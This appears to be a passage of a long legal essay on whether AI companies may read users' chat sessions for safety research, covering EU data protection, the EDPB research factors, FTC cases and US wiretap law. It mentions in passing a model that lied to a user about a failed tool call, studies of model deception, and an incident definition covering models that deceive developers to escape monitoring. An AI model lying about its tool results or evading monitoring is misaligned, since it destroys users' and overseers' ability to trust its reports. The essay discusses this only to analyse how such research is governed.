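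The evidence that people think this way is mixed. Meyer and colleagues found the illusion in a series of 16 tests, described in Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019). In one test, 679 people judged ways of reducing hospital infections, including two safety measures and an experiment comparing them. People objected to such experiments even when they accepted both of the policies involved. *Critical Condition*, a later study of corporate experiments, found instead that people dislike an experiment no more than its worst condition. If that is right, much of the anger at Facebook may have been about hiding friends' happy posts, and people would have objected to that as a permanent policy too.

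Alex London, who co-wrote a defence of the study with Meyer and others in *Nature*, told Carnegie Mellon University that Facebook didn't need explicit consent, because users could expect it to alter its ranking. He still thought that asking for consent would have been better.

Meyer's argument applies most directly when an AI company gives two versions of a model to different users and compares the results. It offers less support for reading sessions, because an argument about the ethics of random assignment can't settle whether a researcher should read what a user wrote. Facebook changed what people saw, but its software did the counting and no researcher saw the text. A safety researcher who opens the nurse's session changes nothing about her experience but may read everything she wrote.

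Meyer also discusses a closer precedent, from the note-taking service Evernote. In 2016, Evernote announced that a few employees could read users' notes to check how well its machine-learning features worked. The company planned to choose the notes at random and remove names and other personal information. Users could opt out, but many protested, and Evernote quickly promised that its staff would read notes for this purpose only if users opted in. Evernote was improving its product and did not claim to be doing research, so users evidently cared more about who would read their notes than about what the reading was called.

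Meyer's more general point does apply here. She argues that an ethical assessment must include the risks of not studying something, and that a company sometimes acts wrongly, or at least less well than it could, when it doesn't examine data it has that would show whether its product is safe. A company that never looked for lies like the one told to the nurse would leave its next customers exposed to them. However, Meyer limits this claim to nonidentifiable data, and a whole session is hard to make nonidentifiable.

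### The six European factors

Under the GDPR's preamble, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company's research can qualify. The GDPR does not define the term, although the European Commission has proposed a definition. In the meantime, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests six factors for deciding what counts, in a draft it adopted for public consultation on 15 April 2026.

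| Factor | What the EDPB looks for |
|---|---|
| Method | A systematic approach with a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, a stated objective |
| Ethics | Adherence to the field's ethical standards, including autonomy, transparency and oversight |
| Verifiability | Methods and conclusions open to criticism, and results shared now or later |
| Independence | Qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish |
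| Objective | An aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, possibly alongside commercial aims |
| Contribution | The potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways |

A project that meets all six factors can be presumed to be scientific research. If it misses any, the company has to show why the work should still qualify, and meeting more of the factors strengthens its case.

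The EDPB illustrates this with an invented generative AI start-up that wants to study bias in AI models. The start-up applies for money from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. It forms a joint group with a university faculty, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research, and the start-up may still use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its online customers' purchases and visits to plan its marketing, which does not count as research. The retailer's own marketing staff do the work, nobody else sees the results and no independent body reviews the project.

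A large AI company's safety team falls between the retailer and the start-up. Its work is much more scientific than the retailer's, but it often lacks the foundation and the university that made the start-up's case easy.

### How a safety team measures up

The team should have little trouble meeting the draft's requirements for method. OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which is stricter than the draft requires. An open-ended search for unknown failures can also qualify if it has a stated objective. An employee who browses alarming sessions without one would have a weaker case.

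A privacy policy is no substitute for ethics review. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) show how a company can apply safeguards internally. They studied how the habits of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed over time. Microsoft's internal ethics, privacy and compliance review approved the project, and automatic filters removed details such as email addresses before the researchers received the conversations. A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers then analysed files that held only labels and measurements. They reported results only for groups of more than 200 users. They relied on Microsoft's general privacy statement rather than on consent to this particular study.

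Internal review is still weaker than the university board in the EDPB's example. Meyer notes that company boards' decisions are almost always advisory, so management can overrule them. After the 2014 controversy, Facebook set up a standing group of five employees to review difficult projects. Private companies can use outside review, as the genetic testing company 23andMe has done for most of its research since about 2009.

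Unpublished work has difficulty meeting the verifiability factor. The draft lets researchers protect trade secrets and share their results later, so a team does not have to publish before it finishes or reveal how its model works. But a team that counts lies about tools every week and shows the figures only to managers resembles the retailer on this factor. Giving the results to an outside evaluator or a regulator might help, since the EDPB mentions publication only as an example of sharing, but it is less certain that this would open the methods to criticism.

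Even published results may be hard to check, because the company cannot release its customers' sessions. Hicke and Tomlinson partly solved this problem by repeating their analysis on the public WildChat collection and releasing their code and classifications. Sheahan and Carroll's replays of WildChat offer a similar check on OpenAI's work.

The independence factor depends on whether researchers can choose their questions and publish unwelcome answers. It does not exclude employees, and most safety researchers easily have the required qualifications. A researcher may find, a week before a model's planned release, that it lies more than its predecessor. If a manager can stop the paper or narrow the question, the team is not independent in the EDPB's sense. A written right to publish would help, and so would giving outside researchers a real say in the study's design. Adding a university's name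 is not enough, as the Facebook study showed.

The last two factors depend on the project. Learning how often models deceive people, and why, could plausibly benefit the public, though the company may also profit from the answer. A new method of forecasting this deception also adds to scientific knowledge. Counting how often one product annoyed its users last month probably doesn't benefit the public or add to scientific knowledge.

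On the published evidence, Deployment Simulation has a good claim to count as research on method, objective and contribution, and a fair one on verifiability. Whether it meets the ethics and independence criteria depends on internal arrangements that outsiders can't see. If the same team had produced the same numbers for an internal dashboard, the claim would be much weaker. That wouldn't make the work unlawful, but the company would have to justify it as security or product work, without the privileges of research.

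Preparatory steps can also count as research. The EDPB would include filtering, sorting and de-identifying data for a study, provided these steps have a clear research objective of their own. Software that searches millions of sessions to find a few hundred for a qualifying study might therefore count too. A safety monitor that scans all traffic anyway would not become research just because someone later wrote a paper about its alerts.

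### Legal duties to watch deployed models

A company might instead argue that the law requires it to read user sessions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause, and to track and report serious incidents. The Act has more detailed monitoring requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but a general chatbot is not normally one of these.

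The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how providers can meet the duties for general-purpose models. The chairs who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code commit to monitoring their models after release and to tracking and reporting incidents. The methods it suggests include collecting user feedback, logging inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy, and monitoring hidden chains of thought. The inclusion of chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest official support for analysing reasoning traces, but it is one suggestion among several and does not require anyone to read a particular customer's session.

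The AI Act also leaves the nurse's other rights in place, because it expressly preserves EU law on data protection and the confidentiality of communications. A company can cite its monitoring duties as evidence that some analysis is necessary. But it must still find a legal ground for that analysis and show that it couldn't have met the duty with less intrusive methods, such as a test on invented prompts or an automated count.

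American states have focused on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. Under California's law, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The lie to the nurse doesn't come close to meeting this definition. Neither law gives a company permission to read what its users write.

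These duties can support automated scanning for severe dangers, with people reading the few sessions that need a closer look. They are a poor justification for reading ordinary sessions to study everyday dishonesty. If staff keep sessions found this way for a later paper on deception, that is a secondary use and needs its own justification.

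## Secondary use under European law

Suppose the nurse lives in the EU and used a personal account, which makes the AI company the controller. The company collected her session to answer a question about dates, and one of its researchers now wants to include it in a study of why models lie about their tools. The GDPR sets several conditions for this, and the company must meet all of them.

The most detailed guidance on these conditions is the EDPB's Guidelines 1/2026, which the board has so far published only as a consultation draft. It relies on guidelines about legitimate interests and pseudonymisation, and cites both in their consultation versions. The EDPB's guidelines on consent and on controllers and processors are final, as is its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, but neither the drafts nor the final documents bind a court.

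### Reusing data for a new purpose

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the company names research as one of its purposes from the start, the EDPB would treat research as a primary purpose, and using the nurse's session for it would not be secondary use. But the company would have to tell her about that purpose when it collects her data, and a phrase such as "to improve our services" is probably too vague to cover a study of deception.

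If the company did not name the new purpose when it collected the data, Article 6(4) of the GDPR normally requires it to compare that purpose with the original one. This would apply, for example, if a product team that does not claim to be doing research wanted to use the nurse's session to improve how the chatbot reads spreadsheets.

| Article 6(4) factor | The nurse's session |
|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Close, since she wanted the model to read her spreadsheet |
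| Context, including her relationship with the company | She wrote in a private chat and may not expect staff to read it |
| Nature of the data | Her epilepsy is health data, which counts against reuse |
| Possible consequences for her | Slight if only software sees the session, serious if a future employer learns of it |
| Safeguards | Encryption, or a code in place of her name, would help |

The team would have a fair chance of passing if it kept only the spreadsheet's format and the failed tool call, but a poor chance if it kept the whole session to design a paid service for people who have lost their jobs.

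Scientific research is exempt from this comparison because the GDPR presumes that it is compatible with the purpose for which the company first collected the data. The company must be able to show that its work is research under the six factors in the EDPB's draft. The presumption does not apply in reverse, so a company that collects data for a study and later wants to use them for a product must carry out the Article 6(4) test.

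### Finding a legal basis

The presumption settles whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, but the company also needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for using personal data. People confuse these two questions partly because of Recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble, which states that a compatible new use needs no separate legal basis and that further use of data for research should count as lawful. The EDPB reads this more narrowly. In its view, a company can often keep its original legal basis but first has to check that this basis suits the research.

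The company's legal basis for answering the nurse was probably that it needed to do so to perform its contract with her. That basis is unlikely to cover the study, because the company can check her dates without studying why models deceive people.

A user's consent covers only the uses they agreed to. If they ticked a box allowing the company to train models on their chats, a study of deception may fall outside that agreement, and the company would then need new consent or another legal basis. To rely on consent, researchers must ask users to agree either to a whole area of research or to each project separately. A setting that was on by default is not consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. Many sessions recorded as opted in may therefore need a different legal basis.

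Legal obligation is a similarly narrow basis for using data. If the AI Act requires a company to investigate a serious incident, the company can use the data that the investigation needs, but the obligation doesn't cover using the data in a later research paper. Private companies can also rely on a task in the public interest, but only if EU or member state law, rather than American law, gives them that task. For most AI companies, the remaining legal basis is legitimate interest.

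The EDPB appears to accept this change of basis. A footnote in its draft describes a controller that relies on a contract for the first use and on legitimate interest for the research, and refers readers to Example 10. But Example 10 is about politicians' public posts, and no other example in the draft covers the case in the footnote. The closest is a research institute that collects publicly accessible social media posts to study a dialect, then reuses them to develop a spelling app for a second study, relying on legitimate interest both times. That is a much easier case than reusing a private conversation about a dismissal.

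### The legitimate-interest test

To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have such an interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. The EDPB applied the same test to AI developers in Opinion 28/2024.

Finding an interest is easy. The EDPB accepts that scientific research can be one, whether or not the company hopes to profit from it.

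Necessity is harder to show, because the company has to consider less intrusive ways of getting the answer. Public WildChat conversations worked fairly well for OpenAI's forecasts of ordinary chat but badly for its forecasts of behaviour involving tools, so a company could more easily justify using private sessions to study tool use. The company must also decide which parts of a session it needs. A researcher who counts lies about tools needs the failed tool call, the trace and the answer, but may not need the nurse's letter.

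In the final step, the company weighs its research against the possible harm to the nurse and what she could reasonably expect. It can often give the research "significant weight", in the EDPB's words, because society benefits from genuine science. According to Opinion 28/2024, telling people about a use is not enough by itself to make them reasonably expect it. The EDPB suggests that researchers consult organisations that represent the people in the data. For example, a safety team could ask a consumer group or a patients' association how its members would feel about researchers reading such sessions.

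Safeguards can improve the balance only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB takes this point from Opinion 28/2024 and gives the compulsory risk assessment as an example of a measure that does not count. A company might instead let users opt out without giving a reason, or have an outside board approve each study. If the remaining risks still outweigh the research, the company has to add more safeguards and repeat the test. If no safeguard is sufficient, it cannot use this legal basis.

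European law could plausibly allow a study in which software filters the sessions and researchers read only a few relevant passages, but almost certainly not a standing permission for staff to browse whole sessions with names attached.

### Health and other sensitive details

Article 9 separately prohibits using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may use such data only if one of the listed exceptions applies, and there is no general exception for contracts or legitimate interests. Even if the company passes the legitimate-interest test, it also needs an Article 9 exception to study the sentence about the nurse's epilepsy.

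One exception is explicit consent. The nurse could give it for her own health data, but not for anyone else's, such as a colleague's sick leave shown on the ward's rota.

Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The EDPB interprets this strictly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear and active choice, to show the information to the general public. A private session doesn't meet this test. A user who sends one friend a share link to a conversation has probably not made it public in this sense either.

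The remaining possibility is an EU or national law that allows research on sensitive data. The EDPB lists laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden that are intended to do this, though it has not reviewed them. Section 27 of Germany's data protection act, for example, permits such research without consent if it is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the person's, which is a stricter test than the ordinary balance of interests. Because the conditions vary between these laws, a company with users across Europe may be able to study only some of their sessions.

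Free text makes this especially difficult because a sensitive detail can appear anywhere in a session, including in the reasoning trace. Researchers can't simply delete one column, as they could with the health answers in a survey. The EDPB counts details that a person states outright, that someone could deduce from the data, or that someone has already inferred. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies even if the information is wrong and the company was not looking for it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

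Software could remove the sensitive sessions first, but it would have to process them to find them, and it would miss some because details such as religion and sexual orientation are hard to detect reliably. People also ask chatbots about their court cases, and Article 10 allows a company to use data about convictions and offences only under official control or where the law authorises it.

For these reasons, Article 9 is the condition that a company is least likely to meet for every session in a large sample.

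### Notice, objection and erasure

The company has to tell users about the study before it begins. The EDPB wants the notice to come early enough for people to think about it and object, with more time if the study is intrusive, uses sensitive data or involves vulnerable people. A chatbot company usually has an email address for each account, so it would struggle to argue that contacting users is too difficult. It also shouldn't delete contact details knowing that it will later want the data for research. The duty to notify is in some tension with de-identification, because the company can't tell whom to notify from a log that no longer identifies the user. The EDPB suggests planning ahead, for example by giving users a web page or privacy dashboard where they can follow the research.

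The nurse's manager also has a right to notice under Article 14, which covers data that a company obtained from someone else. The article makes an exception if giving notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This exception should often apply, since the company would have to investigate who the manager is to notify them. The company should still publish general information about the study. According to the EDPB, Article 14 also covers new personal data that researchers generate during a study. A model grader's note that the nurse is distressed would be an example.

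Article 14 also contains an exception for covert research, where telling people would seriously impair the study. The EDPB gives the example of research on reports of suspected child abuse, where the alleged abusers would inevitably object. The exception does not cover data that a company collects directly from a person, so the company could not keep a study secret from the nurse just because users might write differently if they knew.

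If the company relies on legitimate interest, the nurse can object on grounds relating to her situation. The company may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest, and the EDPB would allow a private company to use this exception where its interest coincides with the public's. But the company must show that the study strictly needs her data and must consider her circumstances. For example, a person with a rare disease might be identifiable even after the company has replaced their name with a code.

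Similarly, a company can refuse to erase data from a study only if deletion would be likely to "render impossible or seriously impair" the research. The EDPB gives the example of a programmer who has changed his first name and wants his old one removed from the public history of a piece of software. An institute studying that history may refuse, because it needs an accurate record of who wrote what. Refusal is harder to justify in a study with many participants, since one deletion is unlikely to affect the result. For example, removing the nurse from OpenAI's sample of 1.3 million conversations would make no noticeable difference. If a company had found only 12 examples of a dangerous failure, it would have a much better case for keeping each of them, so the people whose sessions interest safety researchers most may find it hardest to withdraw them.

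### Storage and safeguards

A company may keep personal data for future research after the original purpose has ended, but not indefinitely just in case they prove useful. The European Data Protection Board expects the company to name at least an area of research, show that the future studies are reasonably foreseeable, and decide which kinds of data they will need. "Scientific research" is too general an area, but "research on why models misreport the results of tool calls" would probably be specific enough. That purpose would justify keeping a failed tool call more readily than a dismissal letter from the same session. The company must also regularly review whether it still needs the data, and in what form.

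All the GDPR's allowances for research depend on the safeguards in Article 89. A company should use anonymous data if the study can succeed with them, and otherwise pseudonymised data. It may use data that directly identify people only when strictly necessary and proportionate. If it processes sensitive data on a large scale, it must first formally assess the risks.

The EDPB gives an example of strong safeguards in which a public agency stores pupils' grades and notes on their behaviour in pseudonymised form. Outside researchers submit a plan for approval, sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the data remotely. They can download totals but not records about individual pupils, and they need ethical approval to see anything about a pupil's health. An AI company could run its session archive in much the same way. The main difference is that school records have known fields, while the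 nurse's letter could identify her even under careful access controls.

### When the chatbot belongs to an employer

If the hospital had bought the chatbot for its staff, the AI company would normally be a processor, bound by the hospital's instructions. It could choose practical details, such as which security software to use, but it could not decide to study the sessions for its own paper. If it did, it would infringe the GDPR and become the controller for that study, with all of a controller's duties and possible liability. The presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose wouldn't help the company, because it was never entitled to choose new purposes for the hospital's data.

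The company needs the hospital's permission even to make a de-identified copy of the sessions for its own research, because removing names is itself a use of personal data.

The hospital could lawfully give the sessions to the company for a study. Under the EDPB's draft, neither would need to carry out the Article 6(4) test, but both would need a legal basis and an exception for any sensitive data, and both would have to make sure staff know about it. They could also design the study together as joint controllers, or the hospital could commission research for its own purposes and keep the company as its processor. The EDPB gives the example of a university that hires a loyalty-card company to analyse shoppers' purchases. The university is the controller even though it never sees the data, because it decided what to study and how.

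A hospital has little reason to agree to any of this unless it benefits, and good reason to refuse if staff have been pasting patients' details into the chatbot. It might be more willing to instruct the company to monitor sessions for faults. OpenAI avoided the issue in Deployment Simulation by leaving out Enterprise accounts, but a study limited to personal accounts may miss failures that occur mainly at work.

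### Confidentiality of communications

The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on private communications, requires member states to stop anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing messages without the users' consent, with limited exceptions. If this rule applied to chatbots, a company could not rely on legitimate interest and would usually need consent to study a session.

The rule probably does not apply to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, though the point seems unsettled. It covers electronic communications services, which since 2020 have included messaging apps such as WhatsApp. These services carry messages between people. The nurse wrote to a program that the company runs, so the company received her message itself and did not carry it to anyone else. The rule could apply if a company builds a model into a messaging or email service and the model reads what people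 write to each other.

Another rule in the same directive applies more clearly. A company needs consent to store information on a user's device or read information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The rule is best known for cookies, but it could also affect a coding agent that works on a customer's computer. Opening a file to fix a bug is part of the service, but copying the file for later research probably isn't.

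### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a bill called the Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law.

The Commission's proposal would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the text, which covers "any research which can also support innovation". The research may serve a commercial interest, but it must add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. These requirements match three of the EDPB's six factors but omit method, verifiability and independence. A safety team whose managers can stop it from publishing would therefore qualify more easily under the Commission's definition than under the EDPB's draft.

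The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, dropped the definition from its first compromise text, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In April 2026, the Council's presidency proposed a principle-based definition instead. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, Science Europe welcomes the progress but asks for further changes, so that the definition depends on how people conduct research and not on whether it is expected to lead to innovation.

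White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, which could have taken some pseudonymised user sessions outside the GDPR. The Council would also allow companies to use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to new safeguards.

In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) adds that companies could train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, but people would have the right to object. The Council would keep the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive but add exceptions to the consent requirement, including one for the security of the user's device. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

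The provisions on training may not help a researcher who only wants to understand why a model lied to the nurse. They would be more relevant if the company later used her session to train the next model to be more honest.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Two of its committees share responsibility for the bill, and their lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's definition largely intact in a joint draft report in June. They have since proposed opposing definitions, as Wyber describes. Salla's follows the OECD's broad definition of research and development, while Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence about commercial interests. Members have tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, according to the privacy group noyb's *Ranking*. Some would confirm that developing and testing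 AI systems can be scientific research, and others would exclude developing, training or optimising AI.

The Parliament can begin negotiating with the Council only once it has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. Under the amendments that favour AI testing, a project like Deployment Simulation would have a strong claim to count as research. Under Kaljurand's definition, a company's own safety team would probably have to show that it works independently of the business.

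## Promises, wiretap law and court orders in the United States

If the nurse lived in California instead of the EU, the company would have more freedom to study her session. The United States has no general counterpart to purpose limitation, so no single federal law stops a company from collecting data to answer a question and then using it for research. Federal privacy statutes mostly cover particular kinds of records, such as hospital, bank and school records, and don't normally cover a personal chatbot account. The limits come from the company's promises to her, wiretap laws decades older than chatbots, newer state privacy statutes, and court orders in lawsuits that may be unrelated to her.

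### When a privacy policy becomes a promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If the company's privacy policy says that employees read conversations only to investigate abuse, and a researcher opens the nurse's session to study lying by the AI, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deceptive. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

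Companies with vague policies benefit from this approach. In Europe, "to improve our services" is probably too vague to cover a study of deception, but in America the FTC would struggle to show that the same phrase is false. The agency would have to argue that the company buried a surprising use in its small print, or that the use was unfair. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unfairness would be hard to show if the company only used software to count failed tool calls, and easier if contractors read whole sessions with names attached.

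A company that has made a narrow promise can't easily escape it by rewriting its policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and then changed its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. In the 2004 settlement, Gateway agreed to get customers' consent before applying any such change to data it already held, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

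The Everalbum case of 2021 is closer to AI research. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and, according to the FTC, led users to believe it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. The feature was on by default for most users. The company also used users' photos to develop face recognition technology. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

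The FTC warned in February 2024 guidance that an AI company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly loosens its terms to train models on data it already has. The guidance is not law, and both Gateway and Everalbum settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on the FTC's theory. But the agency has taken the same view for twenty years, under presidents of both parties.

Suppose the nurse wrote in March, when the company's policy ruled out research on her chats, and the company changed the policy in June to allow safety research. The new policy covers only what she writes from June onwards. The company should ask her permission to study the March session, so it needs a record of the policy and settings that applied to each session. If it trains a deception monitor on sessions it had promised not to use for research, the Everalbum settlement suggests that the FTC might make it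 delete the monitor as well as the data.

### The 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is now investigating two of the companies with the largest stores of user sessions. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that gathers evidence before any lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives the date as 14 October and reports that each demand is over 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. Most of these details come from one unnamed person. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

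Nothing public suggests that the FTC objects to safety research on user sessions. Still, it could use the privacy documents to compare what the companies promised with what they did. The investigation also gives the companies a reason to monitor more, because a company that has to explain its safety incidents is better off if it has looked for them.

### Intercepting and opening messages

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. Courts have generally applied this only to messages in transmission, so a researcher who opens the nurse's session months later isn't intercepting it. A monitor that reads her messages as they arrive comes closer to interception. However, the Act lets a party to a communication, or anyone with one party's prior consent, intercept it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong.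 Another exception covers a provider's staff when interception is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property.

The nurse typed her message to the company's own system and meant it for nobody else, so the company is almost certainly a party to the conversation. For much the same reason, the EU's confidentiality rule probably doesn't apply to the company.

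The harder cases involve a third person. If the nurse connects her email account so that the model can find the dismissal letter, the company reads messages that her manager wrote to her. Her consent is enough under federal law, since she is a party to those emails, but her consent to finding one letter may not cover research on her inbox. If another business builds a customer help chat on the company's model, its users may think that only that business can read what they write.

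The Stored Communications Act prohibits unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts access that the service provider authorises, so a company can let its own staff open stored sessions without violating this rule. The Act is stricter about disclosure. A company that offers the public a communications service, or a remote storage and processing service, generally can't give message contents to outsiders without the user's consent or another exception.

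It is unsettled whether a chatbot company offers either kind of service. The rule for storage and processing protects content only if the provider has no permission to access it to provide other services, so a user who has left model training switched on may have given up this protection. A company that wants to share sessions with a university would be wise to get consent first. Working with outside researchers could therefore create an extra legal problem in the United States, even though it would strengthen the company's claim under European law to be doing research.

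### California's wiretap law and AI vendors

Federal wiretap law requires only one party's consent, but the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires consent from everyone in the conversation. Section 631 covers reading messages in transit, and section 632 covers recording confidential conversations. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, so a class action over 10,000 calls could lead to $50 million in damages.

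Under section 631, a party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, so the nurse would have a weak claim against a company whose chatbot she used directly. The recent cases concern AI vendors that work behind another business. In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiff alleged that Google used its software to listen to his call to Verizon's customer service line. The US District Court for the Northern District of California first dismissed the claim but let him amend it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). In February 2025 it allowed the amended claim to proceed, rejecting all four of Google's defences to the section 631 claim, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

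One defence was that Google was merely Verizon's tool. Courts have used two tests for this. The extension test treats a vendor as an outsider only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while the capability test requires only that it could. The court chose the capability test, following the reasoning of a 2023 ruling, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, according to Goodwin's *AI voice products subject to California Invasion of Privacy claims* (2025). As evidence of capability, the judge cited Google's terms of service, which let it train AI on a business customer's data if that customer agreed, as Pearl Cohen's *Google may be unlawfully eavesdropping with AI according to federal court* notes.

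In August 2025, another judge in the same district adopted the capability test in a case about an AI assistant that took pizza orders by phone (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). Like the earlier decision, this one allowed the claims to proceed without finding that anyone had broken the law.

Defendants have also had some success. Inside Class Actions' *California court dismisses wiretapping claims* (2026) reports that a retailer won a case over its website chat feature because the plaintiff had no evidence that the outside vendor read, or tried to read, messages in transit. The retailer's expert showed that the vendor couldn't have done so. *Popa*, a 2025 appeals court ruling, may cause plaintiffs more trouble because it held that routine tracking of a website visitor was not a concrete enough injury for a federal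 lawsuit. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that claims based only on the ability to misuse data may fail for the same reason. That argument is weaker for conversations as private as the nurse's, and California courts don't have to follow the federal rule on injury.

These cases give vendors a reason not to reserve the right to do safety research on customers' traffic. According to Holland & Knight (2026), plaintiffs suing over generative AI often stress that the vendor can use the data to improve its own models. A contract that allows the vendor to study a business customer's traffic for misaligned behaviour could count against the vendor in the same way, even if the vendor never does so. To do this research in California, a vendor needs consent from the people in the conversation as well as from its business customer.

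### State privacy statutes

About twenty states now have general privacy statutes, and several include something close to purpose limitation. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the state's regulations, whether a use qualifies depends partly on what a consumer would reasonably expect, given the relationship, the type of information and how clearly the company explained the use. The nurse would probably expect the company to find out why her spreadsheet failed to open, but it is less clear that she would expect it to study her session for a paper on deception.

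The CCPA defines research as work that aims to add to public or scientific knowledge and follows applicable ethics and privacy laws. If researchers reuse information that a company collected through its service for another purpose, their study must be compatible with that purpose. The company must also de-identify the information, prevent anyone from re-identifying it, and limit access to the people who need it. These conditions would be hard to meet with a full copy of the nurse's dismissal letter.

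If she asks the company to delete her session, it can refuse on research grounds only if she gave informed consent and deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The GDPR has almost the same condition about harm to the research, but it doesn't require consent for this refusal.

The CCPA is more lenient about work on the company's own product. Its list of business purposes includes internal research for technological development, and checking or maintaining the quality or safety of the company's service. The nurse has a right to limit how the company uses sensitive information, such as her epilepsy, but that right doesn't cover this quality and safety work. The law on new uses still applies, so citing safety doesn't automatically allow the company to read any session.

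Other states have struck the balance differently.

| State law | Ordinary rule for a new use | Room for research |
|---|---|---|
| California's CCPA | Must be proportionate to the original purpose or a compatible disclosed one | Allowed with de-identification and access limits |
| Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act | Needs consent unless necessary for, or compatible with, a disclosed purpose | Exempts internal research to improve or repair products, and public-interest research with independent review |
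| Washington's My Health My Data Act | For health data, needs consent unless necessary for a service the consumer requested | Exempts public or peer-reviewed research with independent review |

Washington's law covers health information that software infers from other facts, so a model's inference in a reasoning trace that a user is depressed could count as health data. Unlike most of these statutes, the law also lets individuals sue.

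The Common Rule seldom requires a company to submit its own study for ethical review, but Virginia and Washington make such review a condition of their exemptions for public research. Virginia also has an easier exemption for internal product research, which requires no review. A safety team there has less reason to publish its work as science if it can do the same analysis as product improvement. Meyer feared that extending the Common Rule would create this incentive.

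### Preserving chats that users had deleted

None of these laws kept ChatGPT users' conversations out of a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build their models, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI wanted to show that its use of the articles was fair, partly because most people use ChatGPT for other things.

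OpenAI was meanwhile deleting conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. The publishers argued that it was destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). Her order applied even if a user had requested deletion or if "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it. OpenAI objected that the order went against its users' expectations of privacy. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection and pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

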